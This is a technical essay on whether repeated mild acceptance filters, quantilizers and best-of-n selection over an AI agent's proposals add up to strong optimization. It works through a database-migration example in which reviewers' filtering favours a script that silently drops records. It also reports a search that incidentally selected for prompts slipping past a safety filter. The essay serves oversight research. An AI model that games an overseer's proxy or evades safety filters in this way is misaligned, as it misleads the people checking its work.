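# Whether many mild acceptance filters add up to strong optimization

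## Threshold acceptance, best-of-n and argmax: the terms of the question

One way to run an AI agent is to have a trusted model propose each action and an overseer, either a person or a second model, accept or reject it. For example, an agent might move a company's customer records from an old database to a new one in 100 steps. At each step, a language model trained to imitate human engineers proposes a command, a file edit or a test to run. The overseer scores the proposal and accepts it if the score reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, the model proposes again. About half of the model's proposals meet the threshold, and the overseer doesn't look for the best possible one.

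A filter like this selects mildly, so the command accepted at any single step looks like those the model produces without it. This appeals to people who worry about AI systems pursuing a flawed objective too hard. But the agent goes through the filter 100 times in one task, and if the developers later train the model on the accepted work, the filter shapes the next model too. The question is whether these mild selections add up to the hard optimization that the design was supposed to avoid.

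### Four ways to select

The base distribution $P_0$ gives the probability $P_0(y)$ that the model proposes $y$ in a given situation, before any selection. The proxy score $s(y)$ is the number the overseer assigns to that proposal. It is a proxy because it stands in for what people want, and it can be wrong. For example, a migration script that silently drops malformed records may score very well on a check that only counts error messages.

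Threshold acceptance takes a proposal if $s(y) \ge t$, where $t$ is the bar. The acceptance rate $q$ is the share of base proposals that pass, so a smaller $q$ means a stricter filter. If the model keeps drawing until something passes, the accepted proposal has the distribution

$$P_t(y) = \begin{cases} P_0(y)/q & \text{if } s(y) \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive this formula for a procedure they call "rewind-and-repeat". The procedure rejects every proposal below the threshold and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If half of proposals pass ($q = 1/2$), each passing proposal becomes twice as likely as before, whether it is brilliant or barely adequate. The procedure needs $1/q$ draws on average.

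A quantilizer fixes the fraction of the base distribution it samples from, instead of a score threshold. It ranks actions by score and samples at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution's probability mass. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a formal definition in which an action above the cut-off gets probability $P_0(y)/q$, an action exactly on the cut-off gets whatever probability remains, and the rest get zero. At $q = 1$, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it ends up choosing the highest-scoring action that the base distribution could produce.

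Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ proposals and keeps the one with the highest score. Write $F(y)$ for the share of base draws that score no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ for the share that score strictly lower. The highest of $n$ draws lies at or below some level only if all $n$ of them do, so, when no two proposals tie, best-of-$n$ picks $y$ with probability

$$B_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

Argmax picks the highest-scoring option in a set $A$:

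$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in A} s(y).$$

Best-of-$n$ is an argmax, over the $n$ proposals that happened to come up. That already suggests how little the word settles on its own.

### Fixed bars, fixed fractions and rejections

At a single step, threshold acceptance with the bar at the median score gives the same distribution as a top-half quantilizer, ties aside. Across steps, the two can differ. If the overseer keeps one bar for the whole migration, 90% of proposals may clear it at an easy step, where it filters out very little, while only one in a thousand may clear it at a hard step, where it selects very strongly. A quantilizer selects equally strongly at both steps but doesn't ensure quality, since the top half of a bad set of proposals may still be bad. The rule "accept anything good enough" therefore doesn't specify how strongly the overseer selects, because that depends on how often the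 base model's proposals are good enough.

How the agent handles rejections matters as much. Resampling until something passes gives the distribution above. If the agent instead accepts a second draw without checking it after one rejection, a passing proposal becomes only $2 - q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, which is less than double however strict the filter is. With a filter that passes the top half of proposals, this agent ends up with a passing proposal three times in four.

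The overseer could also halt the agent after rejecting a command. The agent's chance of carrying out any particular command $y$ then never exceeds $P_0(y)$, because no new command replaces the rejected one. This is the safest rule with respect to drift, but an agent that keeps halting is not much use, and stopping midway through a database migration can itself be disastrous. From here on, threshold acceptance means acceptance with resampling unless stated otherwise.

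### Measuring the selection in nats

To ask whether selection accumulates, one needs a quantity to add up. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution after selection, $P$, and the base distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)}.$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an outcome has become. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, weighted by how often each outcome occurs after selection. If selection changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the divergence is 0. If the base distribution is a fair coin and selection always yields heads, the ratio for heads is 2 and the divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms, and one bit equals 0.693 nats. The divergence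 is infinite if selection ever yields an outcome that the base distribution could not.

For threshold acceptance the sum is very easy. Every surviving outcome has the same density ratio, $1/q$, and the average of a constant is that constant, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, P_0) = \ln \frac{1}{q}.$$

A filter that accepts a fraction p of draws produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is exactly ln(1/p) nats, however the scores are distributed and whether or not they measure anything worthwhile. The divergence is 0.693 nats, or one bit, for a top-half filter and 2.303 nats for a top-tenth filter. Each further bit halves the acceptance rate and doubles the expected number of draws.

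Researchers had long used $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ as the KL divergence of best-of-$n$, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Even always choosing the good output would give a divergence of only $\ln 2$, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when every output is so improbable that the $n$ draws almost never repeat one. This condition generally holds for long passages of text but not for short answers. When the researchers tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as a request for the capital of France, the formula was already a loose bound at around 20 draws. Many steps in an agent's task probably resemble the short answers, because there are few sensible ways to do something like open a file.

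If the overseer's score is only pass or fail, best-of-$n$ is equivalent to resampling until an output passes, with at most $n$ attempts, and keeping the last output if none pass. As $n$ grows, this approaches threshold acceptance. The ceiling of $\ln 2$ in the two-output example is therefore the KL divergence of a filter that accepts the top half of outputs.

When scores are fine-grained, the rules differ in a way that complicates the word "mild". No outcome becomes more than $n$ times likelier under best-of-$n$, because each of the $n$ draws gives it only one more chance to appear. A threshold filter with $q = 1/n$ has the same cap, and yet its divergence is higher:

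| Cap on the density ratio | Threshold acceptance (nats) | Best-of-n, upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 2.303 | 1.403 |
| 100 | 4.605 | 3.615 |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 5.909 |

Another way to compare them is by win rate, the chance that the selected output outscores a fresh draw from the base distribution. Beirami and colleagues show that threshold acceptance wins with probability $1 - q/2$ and best-of-$n$ with probability at most $n/(n+1)$. A top-half filter and best-of-3 therefore both win about 75% of the time on fine-grained scores. Best-of-3 drifts less from the base distribution, by 0.432 nats against 0.693 for the filter. However, it takes three draws where the filter needs two on average, and it triples the probability of the very top proposals where the filter doubles it. Which is gentler depends on whether average drift or the most inflated outcome matters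 more.

The difference can matter a lot for safety, because a small KL divergence does not by itself rule out a dangerous change in the probability of a rare action. For example, a policy might behave like the base distribution 99% of the time and otherwise take one particular action whose base probability is one in a hundred million. That action becomes about a million times likelier, but the KL divergence is only about 0.13 nats, less than a fifth of what a top-half filter produces.

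### The guarantee for one step

The safety argument for quantilizers rests on the density ratio for this reason. Suppose each action has a hidden cost $c(y) \ge 0$ which the proxy score misses, such as the damage from those silently dropped records. Nobody needs to know what the cost function is. A quantilizer with distribution $Q$ never makes an action more than $1/q$ times likelier, so $Q(y) \le P_0(y)/q$ for every $y$. Multiplying both sides by the cost and summing gives

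$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_y P_0(y)\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[c].$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be with no selection. If the imitating model proposes a destructive command once in 10,000 times, a top-tenth quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000. An argmax over the same commands has no such limit, because it picks the destructive command every time if that command has the highest score. The bound also holds for threshold acceptance, where $q$ is the acceptance rate at that step, so a fixed threshold gives the weakest protection at steps where few proposals pass it.

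Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as an alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, gives the example of a maximizer told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Strategies like that tend to be ones a human would almost never try, so they are rare if the base distribution reflects human behaviour. A quantilizer can make them only somewhat less rare, while still favouring actions that do the job better than the average human attempt. Taylor also proved that, among strategies that keep hidden harm within a given multiple of the base distribution's, none achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer.

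Satisficing, an older idea, means settling for any option that reaches an adequate level. The standard objection is that an agent told to satisfice might build a maximizer to do its work, since a maximizer will certainly meet the threshold. A quantilizer avoids this if its base distribution hardly ever proposes building a maximizer. The same is true of threshold acceptance, whose protection comes far more from the source of the proposals than from the modesty of the threshold. An overseer who applies a modest threshold to the output of a powerful search has no bound of this kind relative to human behaviour.

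The bound assumes that the cost is never negative. Carey considers hidden effects that can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad. Human behaviour might then look harmless on average only because large benefits offset large harms, and a filter could keep the harms and discard the benefits. In that setting, only plain imitation retains a guarantee.

Jermyn (2022) raised a practical objection in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, arguing that quantilizing a generative model yields only a few bits of optimization for a large amount of sampling, and that developers would probably do better with a bigger model trained for longer. The sampling required for a single decision does grow quickly, since ten bits take about a thousand draws and twenty bits about a million. But one hundred top-half filters spread over separate decisions need only about 200 draws in total.

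### Matching an argmax, over what?

Saying that those hundred filters "amount to an argmax" has no meaning until we specify the set $A$ over which the argmax is taken. In the database migration, $A$ could be the two or so proposals that the overseer looks at in one step, or every command the model might have proposed there. It could also be a thousand complete runs of the task, or every complete run the model is capable of producing. If the model had just ten plausible commands at each step, there would be $10^{100}$ such runs. $A$ could even include sequences that the model would never produce, which filtering cannot reach because a filter only accepts or rejects what is proposed. Matching the best of $10^{100}$ runs would mean that the mildness of each filter had not limited the overall optimization, whereas matching the best of two commands at each step would be unremarkable.

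The question therefore has to be narrower. Given a base distribution over complete outcomes, a proxy score, an acceptance rule and the number of times the overseer applies it, how far is the resulting distribution from the base distribution, measured by KL divergence and by the largest density ratio? Does it concentrate on the argmax over some set and, if so, which set? How much of the $1/q$ bound on expected cost still holds?

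Whether mild filters add up to strong optimization depends on what the overseer filters each time. The overseer might score the same proposal repeatedly, as when several reviewers must all approve one command. The checks then form a single decision, and a later check matters only if it can reject something the earlier ones let through.

In the 100-step migration, each check evaluates a new proposal for a new decision, and the selection applies to the sequence as a whole. Beirami and colleagues have a bound for best-of-$n$ applied to a text block by block, and this bound grows with the number of blocks. MIRI notes Taylor's own finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

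Filtering can also be repeated through training. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers sample outputs from a model, keep those that pass a filter and train the model on them. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-$n$ outputs in much this way. If the developers repeat the process, the outputs come from the newly trained model, so the base distribution has moved. A top-half filter still moves the distribution one bit from the latest model, but the distance that matters for safety is the distance from the original, human-like model.

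## Filtering the same proposal repeatedly

Suppose the company running the migration requires ten reviews per command instead of one. The model proposes a command, and the reviewers check it one after another. If any reviewer rejects it, the model proposes another, which starts again at the first review. Ten reviews can leave the selection exactly as strong as it was with one, or raise the density ratio from 2 to over 1,000.

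Let $q_i$ be the share of proposals reaching review $i$ that pass it. The share of base proposals that survive all $k$ reviews is then $q_1 q_2 \cdots q_k$. If every reviewer gives a consistent yes or no, the formula for a single filter carries over, with this product in place of $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_k \,\|\, P_0) = \ln \frac{1}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_k} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{1}{q_i}.$$

A review that passes everything it receives adds $\ln 1$, which is zero.

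### One score, one fixed bar

If all ten reviewers use the same exact score and the same bar, any command that passes the first review passes the other nine. So only $q_1$ is below 1, and the total stays at $\ln(1/q)$. For a filter that passes the top half, the total is 0.693 nats even after a thousand reviews.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this limit in AI-written code. They had models generate solutions to problems from the HumanEval benchmark, whose automatic tests are incomplete, until one passed. They then ran the passing solutions through HumanEval+, which tests the same problems much more thoroughly, and some failed. More resampling cannot lower the share of these false positives on a given problem, because every new solution faces the same incomplete tests. Weaker models produced more false positives, and several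 could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard ones, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong.

This ceiling limits how much repeated checks can help in getting good code out of a weak model. It also stops them from pushing the model towards extreme scores, which is fairly reassuring for someone worried about over-optimization.

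### A bar that rises with the survivors

The result changes if each reviewer in turn ranks the proposals that arrive and keeps the best half. Every $q_i$ then equals $q$, so $k$ rounds leave the top $q^k$ of the base distribution. Ten such rounds leave the top 1 in 1,024 (6.93 nats), and twenty leave roughly the top one in a million. The same happens without explicit ranking if reviewers' standards rise with the quality of what they see.

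Best-of-$n$ compounds in the same way. If one person picks the best of $n$ proposals, and a second person picks the best of $m$ such winners, the result is the best of all $mn$. If $F$ is the probability that a single proposal scores no higher than a given level, the probability for the first winner is $F^n$, and for the second it is $(F^n)^m = F^{mn}$. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses the general form, in which $M$ rounds of best-of-$N$ equal a single best-of-$N^M$, so ten rounds of best-of-two equal a single best-of-1,024.

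When draws almost never repeat, one round of best-of-two moves the distribution 0.193 nats from where that round began. Ten rounds move it 5.93 nats from the base distribution, although the per-round KL divergences sum to only 1.93. The sum is too low because each round's figure averages over everything that survives that round, including mediocre proposals that later rounds eliminate. Most of the proposals that remain at the end had their probability nearly doubled in every round. A developer who capped each round's divergence and summed the caps would therefore underestimate the total by a factor of three. With threshold filters, the per-round divergences do add up to the total, because each round raises every survivor's probability by the same factor.

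Both procedures tend to the argmax over all outputs with nonzero probability under the base distribution. For best-of-$n$, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Faster WIND* that the repeated process converges, for any $n$ of at least two, to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. When a single numerical score decides which output wins, such a policy must always produce a top-scoring output. If there is only one top output $y^*$, the KL divergence ends at $\ln(1/P_0(y^*))$, so the final pressure depends on how rare the best output was under the base distribution.

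If the $10^{100}$ possible runs of the migration were all equally likely, and reviewers ranked complete runs, only about 332 halvings would isolate the best one. But the reviewers would need to start with a pool of roughly $10^{100}$ runs. With a pool of 1,024, ten halvings leave only the best run in that pool. Filtering further without a much larger starting pool requires a way to refill the pool with new proposals that resemble the survivors.

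### Reaching one-in-ten-billion events with mild thresholds

Structural engineers have such a method. They need to know, for example, how likely an earthquake is to bring down a well-designed building, and that probability may be too small for ordinary simulation to produce a single collapse. Au and Beck (2001), in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, introduced a way to estimate such probabilities through a series of more common events. Their method is closely related to multilevel splitting, which Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, trace to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951.

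The engineer simulates perhaps 1,000 random cases, ranks them by how close they come to failure and keeps the top tenth, which sets the bar. Each of these 100 cases starts a chain of small random changes. If a change would take a case below the bar, the engineer rejects it and keeps the previous version. The rule for proposing changes ensures that the refilled set of 1,000 has the same distribution as randomly drawn cases that clear the bar. The engineer then raises the bar to the top tenth of the new set and repeats the process. According to *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026), engineers usually let 10 to 30% of cases through at each level. A stricter cutoff brings back the original problem of estimating a rare event, and a looser one requires too many levels.

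Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, tests the method on a case with a known answer, in which the sum of two random inputs exceeds a critical value about once in ten billion direct draws. Keeping the top tenth of samples nine times in succession reached that event with 9,100 samples in total and estimated its probability at 1.58 in ten billion. Zuev then tried 1,000 inputs and a similarly rare event. In one run, with 3,000 samples per level, no samples in the first six levels reached the event, but 3, 6, 59 and 582 did in the next four. Someone who checked only the early levels would have concluded that the process never produced the extreme event.

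The method works on language models too. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) searched for random prompts that make a model write very long responses. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, repeatedly keeping the tenth of prompts with the longest responses raised the minimum length to 878 tokens (word fragments), then 1,719, then 8,118. About a third of the prompts in the last set drew responses of 20,000 tokens or more, which implies that a random prompt has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of doing so. The search took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of independent prompts would have produced about one such response.

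As a side effect of that search, the share of prompts blocked by the provider's safety filter fell from 73% for the original prompts to about 30% by the fourth level. The researchers were selecting for long responses, and a blocked prompt doesn't get one, so they were also selecting for prompts that get past the filter.

The refilling step matters as much as the thresholds because it determines which distribution the survivors represent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, refill by altering a small model's internal activations, guided by a fitted approximation of how those activations normally vary, so errors in that approximation can affect their estimates. Retraining a model on its accepted outputs also refills the pool, but introduces its own errors.

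### An overseer who wavers

So far the reviewers have been perfectly consistent. Real ones are not: a person may approve a command in the morning and reject it after lunch, and a language model that samples its verdicts may do the same within seconds. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the overseer accepts proposal $x$ on any one occasion. If the judgements are independent, the distribution after $k$ rounds is

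$$P_k(x) = \frac{P_0(x)\,a(x)^k}{\sum_y P_0(y)\,a(y)^k}.$$

*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single round of this kind of filtering is equivalent to maximizing a reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the base distribution. With the penalty's weight set to 1, the reward is $\ln a(x)$ after one round and $k \ln a(x)$ after $k$ rounds. Repetition therefore acts like lowering the penalty's weight, and the distribution converges on whatever the overseer accepts most reliably.

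Suppose the model can propose two scripts for one step of the migration. The common one logs every malformed record, and reviewers accept it 90% of the time because the warnings sometimes lead them to reject it. The other silently drops those records. It makes up 1 in 1,000 proposals, and reviewers accept it 99% of the time because they see a clean log. Each round of review multiplies the odds of the second script against the first by $0.99/0.90 = 1.1$.

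| Rounds | Silent script's share of survivors | Proposals surviving every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.26% | 35% |
| 50 | 10.5% | 0.58% |
| 73 | 51% | 0.094% |
| 100 | 93% | 0.039% |

No single review in this example looks like strong selection. The first one rejects a tenth of proposals and moves the distribution by about 0.000005 nats. After 100 rounds, the distribution has moved 6.2 nats in total, close to the 6.9 nats that would result from always choosing the silent script. But about 2,500 proposals must enter for one to pass all 100 rounds (last column).

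Noise also makes a fixed bar favour proposals that score further above it. Suppose the overseer reads each score with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. A proposal exactly at the bar passes half the time, and one two points above it passes about 98% of the time. The higher-scoring proposal is therefore roughly 800 times as likely to pass ten independent readings. The repeated checks favour scores well above the bar even though the overseer never tried to find the best proposal.

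There is still a limit to how strongly repeated filtering can optimize, though it may be high. If there are proposals the overseer never rejects, the process converges on them and keeps their relative proportions from the base distribution. When they make up a large share of that distribution, even endless repetition optimizes only mildly. Each round also changes the distribution less when acceptance rates are close to 100%. If the two scripts had passed 99% and 99.9% of the time, the rarer one would have needed about 763 rounds to become as common as the other, instead of 73.

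Filtering the same proposal repeatedly adds selection only if each round is a fresh judgement. A deterministic model run ten times on the same input gives the same verdict every time, including any mistake, so the nine later runs add no selection.

### Reviewers with different criteria

A company that wants ten reviews would do better to have each reviewer check something different. One might check speed, another security and a third whether the script can be undone. The accepted commands are then the ones that every reviewer allows, whatever the order of the reviews.

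How far repeated filtering narrows the base distribution depends on how the criteria overlap. Ten unrelated criteria that each pass half of proposals leave 1 in 1,024, the same amount of selection as ranking on a single score and keeping the top half ten times in a row. If the criteria mostly agree, later reviewers reject little and the total selection stays near that of one filter. Conflicting criteria can select strongly even when each looks lenient. If speed and security each pass half of proposals but only 1% satisfy both, the two reviews together apply 4.6 nats of selection. If no proposal satisfies both, the model keeps proposing indefinitely.

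Unlike repeated ranking, this process does not approach the argmax of any reviewer's score, because each review treats everything above its bar alike. Different criteria can also catch errors that repeating one criterion cannot. The fuller tests in HumanEval+, for example, exposed bad solutions that the original tests would have passed no matter how often they were run. But if ten unrelated criteria each accept the top half of commands, every command that meets all ten becomes 1,024 times likelier, including any flawed ones. The silent script can be one of those commands if none of the ten reviewers compares the number of records before and after the migration.

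## Filtering a long series of separate decisions

If the company goes back to one review per command, with a top-half filter at every step, the probability of a complete run doubles 100 times, an increase by a factor of about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

### Divergence adds across steps

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its commands, each given the commands before it. The density ratio of a run is therefore the product of the ratios at its steps, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, write this out for text, where each step is a token. Averaging over filtered runs gives the chain rule:

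$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big) \Big].$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $y_{<t}$ is everything before step $t$. If the overseer accepts a fraction $q$ at every step, each term equals $\ln(1/q)$ and the total is $T \ln(1/q)$. For the migration, the total is 69.3 nats, or 100 bits.

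If acceptance rates vary and $q$ is the lowest, $T \ln(1/q)$ is an upper limit on the total. A run with 50 steps where 90% of proposals pass and 50 steps where half pass comes to about 40 nats. A single step where only one proposal in a thousand passes adds 6.9 nats, as much as ten steps where half pass.

The sum is exact for any selection rule, including best-of-$n$, because each selection here acts on a new choice and doesn't change earlier ones. Adding up rounds of best-of-two on a single proposal, by contrast, underestimated the total.

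An auditor who checks commands one at a time will see little of this, because the filter at most doubles the probability of any single command. The pattern shows up only across the whole run. An unfiltered model would produce 20 above-median commands in a row about once in a million attempts.

Beirami and colleagues prove a matching result for best-of-$n$. They consider a procedure that writes text in blocks of $B$ tokens. It draws $n$ candidates for the next block, keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from there. If $\pi$ is the resulting distribution and $|y|$ is the length of the finished text, then

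$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, P_0) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left\lceil \frac{|y|}{B} \right\rceil\right] \left(\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}\right).$$

The first factor is the expected number of blocks, and the second is the bound for a single choice. The proof removes one block at a time. The log ratio of the whole text is the log ratio of the first block plus that of the rest, given the first block. The single-choice bound applies to the first block. The rest is a shorter text generated by the same procedure, so the argument repeats until the text ends.

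The proof holds for any source of scores. However, the expected length is that of the selected texts, so a preference for longer runs also increases the number of selections. If an overseer's preference for small, cautious commands lengthens the migration from 100 steps to 150, the run passes through 50 more filters.

Beirami and colleagues add that choosing block by block in effect scores exponentially many complete texts, while the divergence grows only linearly with the number of blocks. For example, two candidates for each of 100 blocks could combine into $2^{100}$ texts. Picking the best candidate in each block is still weaker than picking the best of $2^{100}$ independently written texts, and a worked example shows by how much.

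### One hundred steps with normally distributed scores

Suppose the scores of the model's proposals at every step follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, regardless of what happened earlier. A run's score is the sum of its 100 step scores, so unfiltered runs average 0, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} = 10$.

The upper half of a standard normal distribution averages $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$. If each of 100 decisions is filtered to the top half, the total score for a run therefore averages 79.8, about eight standard deviations above the unfiltered mean, and 95% of filtered runs score between 68 and 92.

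An unfiltered run scores 79.8 or more about once in $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ attempts. Choosing the best of many complete unfiltered runs would therefore take roughly $10^{15}$ runs to match a filtered run, which uses about 200 proposals.

This gap widens with the number of steps $T$, because the filtered total grows in proportion to $T$ while the spread of unfiltered totals grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

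| Steps | Filtered average, in standard deviations of unfiltered runs | Unfiltered runs needed for one as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 170 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 120 million |
| 100 | 8.0 | $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 200 | 11.3 | $1.3 \times 10^{29}$ |

The exponential growth does not depend on the normal distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) considers independent steps whose scores lie between 0 and 1. To raise the average score by $\epsilon$ over $m$ steps, someone choosing among whole sequences needs at least on the order of $e^{2m\epsilon^2}$ sequences, while someone choosing at every step needs a number of candidates per step that doesn't depend on the length. For example, if half of proposals pass a check, taking the better of two at each of 100 steps gives 75 passes on average. An unfiltered run gets at least 75 about once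 in 3.5 million attempts. However, choosing at every step requires the overseer to score every step, which may take a lot of work.

Real steps depend on one another. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) studies sequences in which each step depends on the one before. It shows that best-of-$n$ on whole sequences still approaches the best possible trade-off between score and divergence, provided that $n$ grows as $e^{m\delta}$, where $m$ is the number of steps and $\delta$ is the divergence allowed per step. The number of complete runs to choose among therefore still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

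Choosing early and often also helps in practice, at least for text. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tests this on 1,024 prompts, with 256-token responses and several objectives. Choosing among four candidates for every 16-token block gave a higher worst-case reward than choosing the best of 16 whole responses.

### Which argmax the filters match

In the normal example, the top-half filters do about as well as an argmax over $10^{15}$ complete runs. Other argmaxes leave them far behind.

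| Selection rule | Average total | KL divergence (nats) | Proposals drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Best of two at every step | 56 | 19.3 | 200 |
| Top half at every step | 80 | 69.3 | about 200 |
| Best of $10^{15}$ complete runs | 80 | 33.5 | $10^{17}$ |
| Best of three at every step | 85 | 43.2 | 300 |
| Top $2^{-100}$ of complete runs | 116 | 69.3 | about $10^{32}$ |
| Best of 100 at every step | 251 | 361.5 | 10,000 |

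Best-of-100 at every step still takes fairly little compute, and it triples the total that the top-half filters reach. It would take around $10^{138}$ unfiltered runs to match that total. The model could produce even better runs, since normally distributed scores have no maximum.

A single filter that accepts the top $2^{-100}$ of complete runs by total score also applies 100 bits of selection, but it yields 116 points instead of 80 because strong steps can make up for weak ones. In a typical run that passes, about 12 of the 100 steps score below the median, and the step-by-step overseer would have rejected those steps.

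The step filters use much of their selection to keep every step at or above the median, which a high total does not require. The smallest divergence that could raise the average total to 79.8 is 31.8 nats, less than half of what the filters use. Reaching that minimum means weighting proposals by an exponential function of their score, instead of treating all proposals above the bar alike. Best-of-three comes closer to this weighting, so it gets a higher total than the filters with less divergence.

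The table also qualifies the remark about exponentially many texts. Best-of-two at every step selects the best of $2^{100}$ combinations, but one unfiltered run in 120 million would reach its average of 56. The combinations all reuse the same 200 proposals, so they vary much less than $2^{100}$ separate runs would. The number of unfiltered runs needed to match the selection still grows exponentially with length, but far more slowly than the number of combinations.

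With a coarser score, the same filters would maximize the total. Suppose the overseer gives each step 1 point for a pass and 0 for a failure, and half of proposals pass. After filtering, every run scores 100 out of 100, the highest total any run can get. An enormous number of runs share that score, and the filters don't change how likely those runs are relative to one another.

### A hundred bits from a perfect optimizer

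Another way to judge 100 bits of selection is to compare it with a 100-bit message from a perfect optimizer. One argument against quantilizers holds that a quantilizer at $2^{-n}$ performs about as well, on any goal, as a perfect optimizer limited to $n$ bits of output. Limiting a dangerous optimizer's output is an old safety proposal that many researchers find inadequate. If the two methods are equivalent, those researchers should find quantilizing inadequate too.

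The optimizer does at least as well because it can choose from a long numbered list of strategies sampled from the base distribution. About one in $2^n$ belongs to the top $2^{-n}$, so the first few multiples of $2^n$ entries probably include one. The optimizer can then send that strategy's number, which takes a few more than $n$ bits. With three extra bits, the chance that the list contains no such strategy is about 0.03%.

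Conversely, suppose the base distribution gives the best strategy that $n$ bits can describe a probability of at least $2^{-(n+c)}$, for some small constant $c$. Then every strategy in the top $2^{-(n+c)}$ of the distribution scores at least as well, so a slightly stricter quantilizer matches the optimizer.

The numbered-list argument works for any base distribution, but the converse needs one in which every strategy with a short description is reasonably likely. Random computer programs might satisfy this, but a model that imitates engineers does not. For example, such a model might propose "Delete the old database first" only once in a billion times (about 30 bits), even though the instruction is short. With a human-like base distribution, the quantilizer resembles an optimizer that can only pick from a numbered list of human-like samples. That is much more restrictive than letting an optimizer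 write any $n$ bits.

The argument also compares only scores. Two procedures can score equally well but choose very different strategies, so equal scores do not imply equal hidden harm, and the case for quantilizers depends on hidden harm.

The natural extension to $T$ decisions is an optimizer that sends $n$ bits at each step, or $Tn$ bits in total. The "few more" bits now matter because the optimizer may need them at every step. In the normal example, one bit per step lets it choose between two samples and average a total of 56, while two bits let it choose among four and average 103. The top-half filters average 80, so they are equivalent to between 100 and 200 bits over the run.

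An optimizer that sent 100 bits in one message at the start could choose among $2^{100}$ complete runs and average about 115. But it could not react to problems during the migration, while an optimizer that sends one bit per step can. To use separate bits as effectively as one long message, an optimizer or an overseer would have to choose each bit with the end of the run in mind.

### Scoring the step or where it leads

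In the normal example, an overseer could score the current step alone or the expected total of the whole run. Because the steps are independent, both scores rank the proposals in the same order. They differ once a step affects what later steps can achieve.

For instance, suppose the model is equally likely to copy the customer records in one batch or one by one, and both methods look equally good. Half of the model's proposals for the final verification would pass after a batch copy, but only one in 20 would pass after copying one by one. An overseer who scores the copying step by itself accepts both methods equally often, and if the agent has copied one by one, most of its verification proposals then fail. A filter on complete runs would keep ten runs with a batch copy for every run that copied one by one.

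An overseer can get the same effect step by step by scoring each proposal on its prospects, as Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show. Let $\tau(y)$ be 1 if a complete run passes a final test and 0 otherwise. Let $V(y_{1:t})$ be the probability that the run will pass if the base model continues without filtering after step $t$. If the overseer accepts proposals with probability proportional to $V$, each step multiplies the probability of the run by $V(y_{1:t})/V(y_{1:t-1})$. When these factors are multiplied together, everything cancels except the two ends:

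$$\frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{V(y_{1:t})}{V(y_{1:t-1})} = \frac{\tau(y)}{V(\text{start})}.$$

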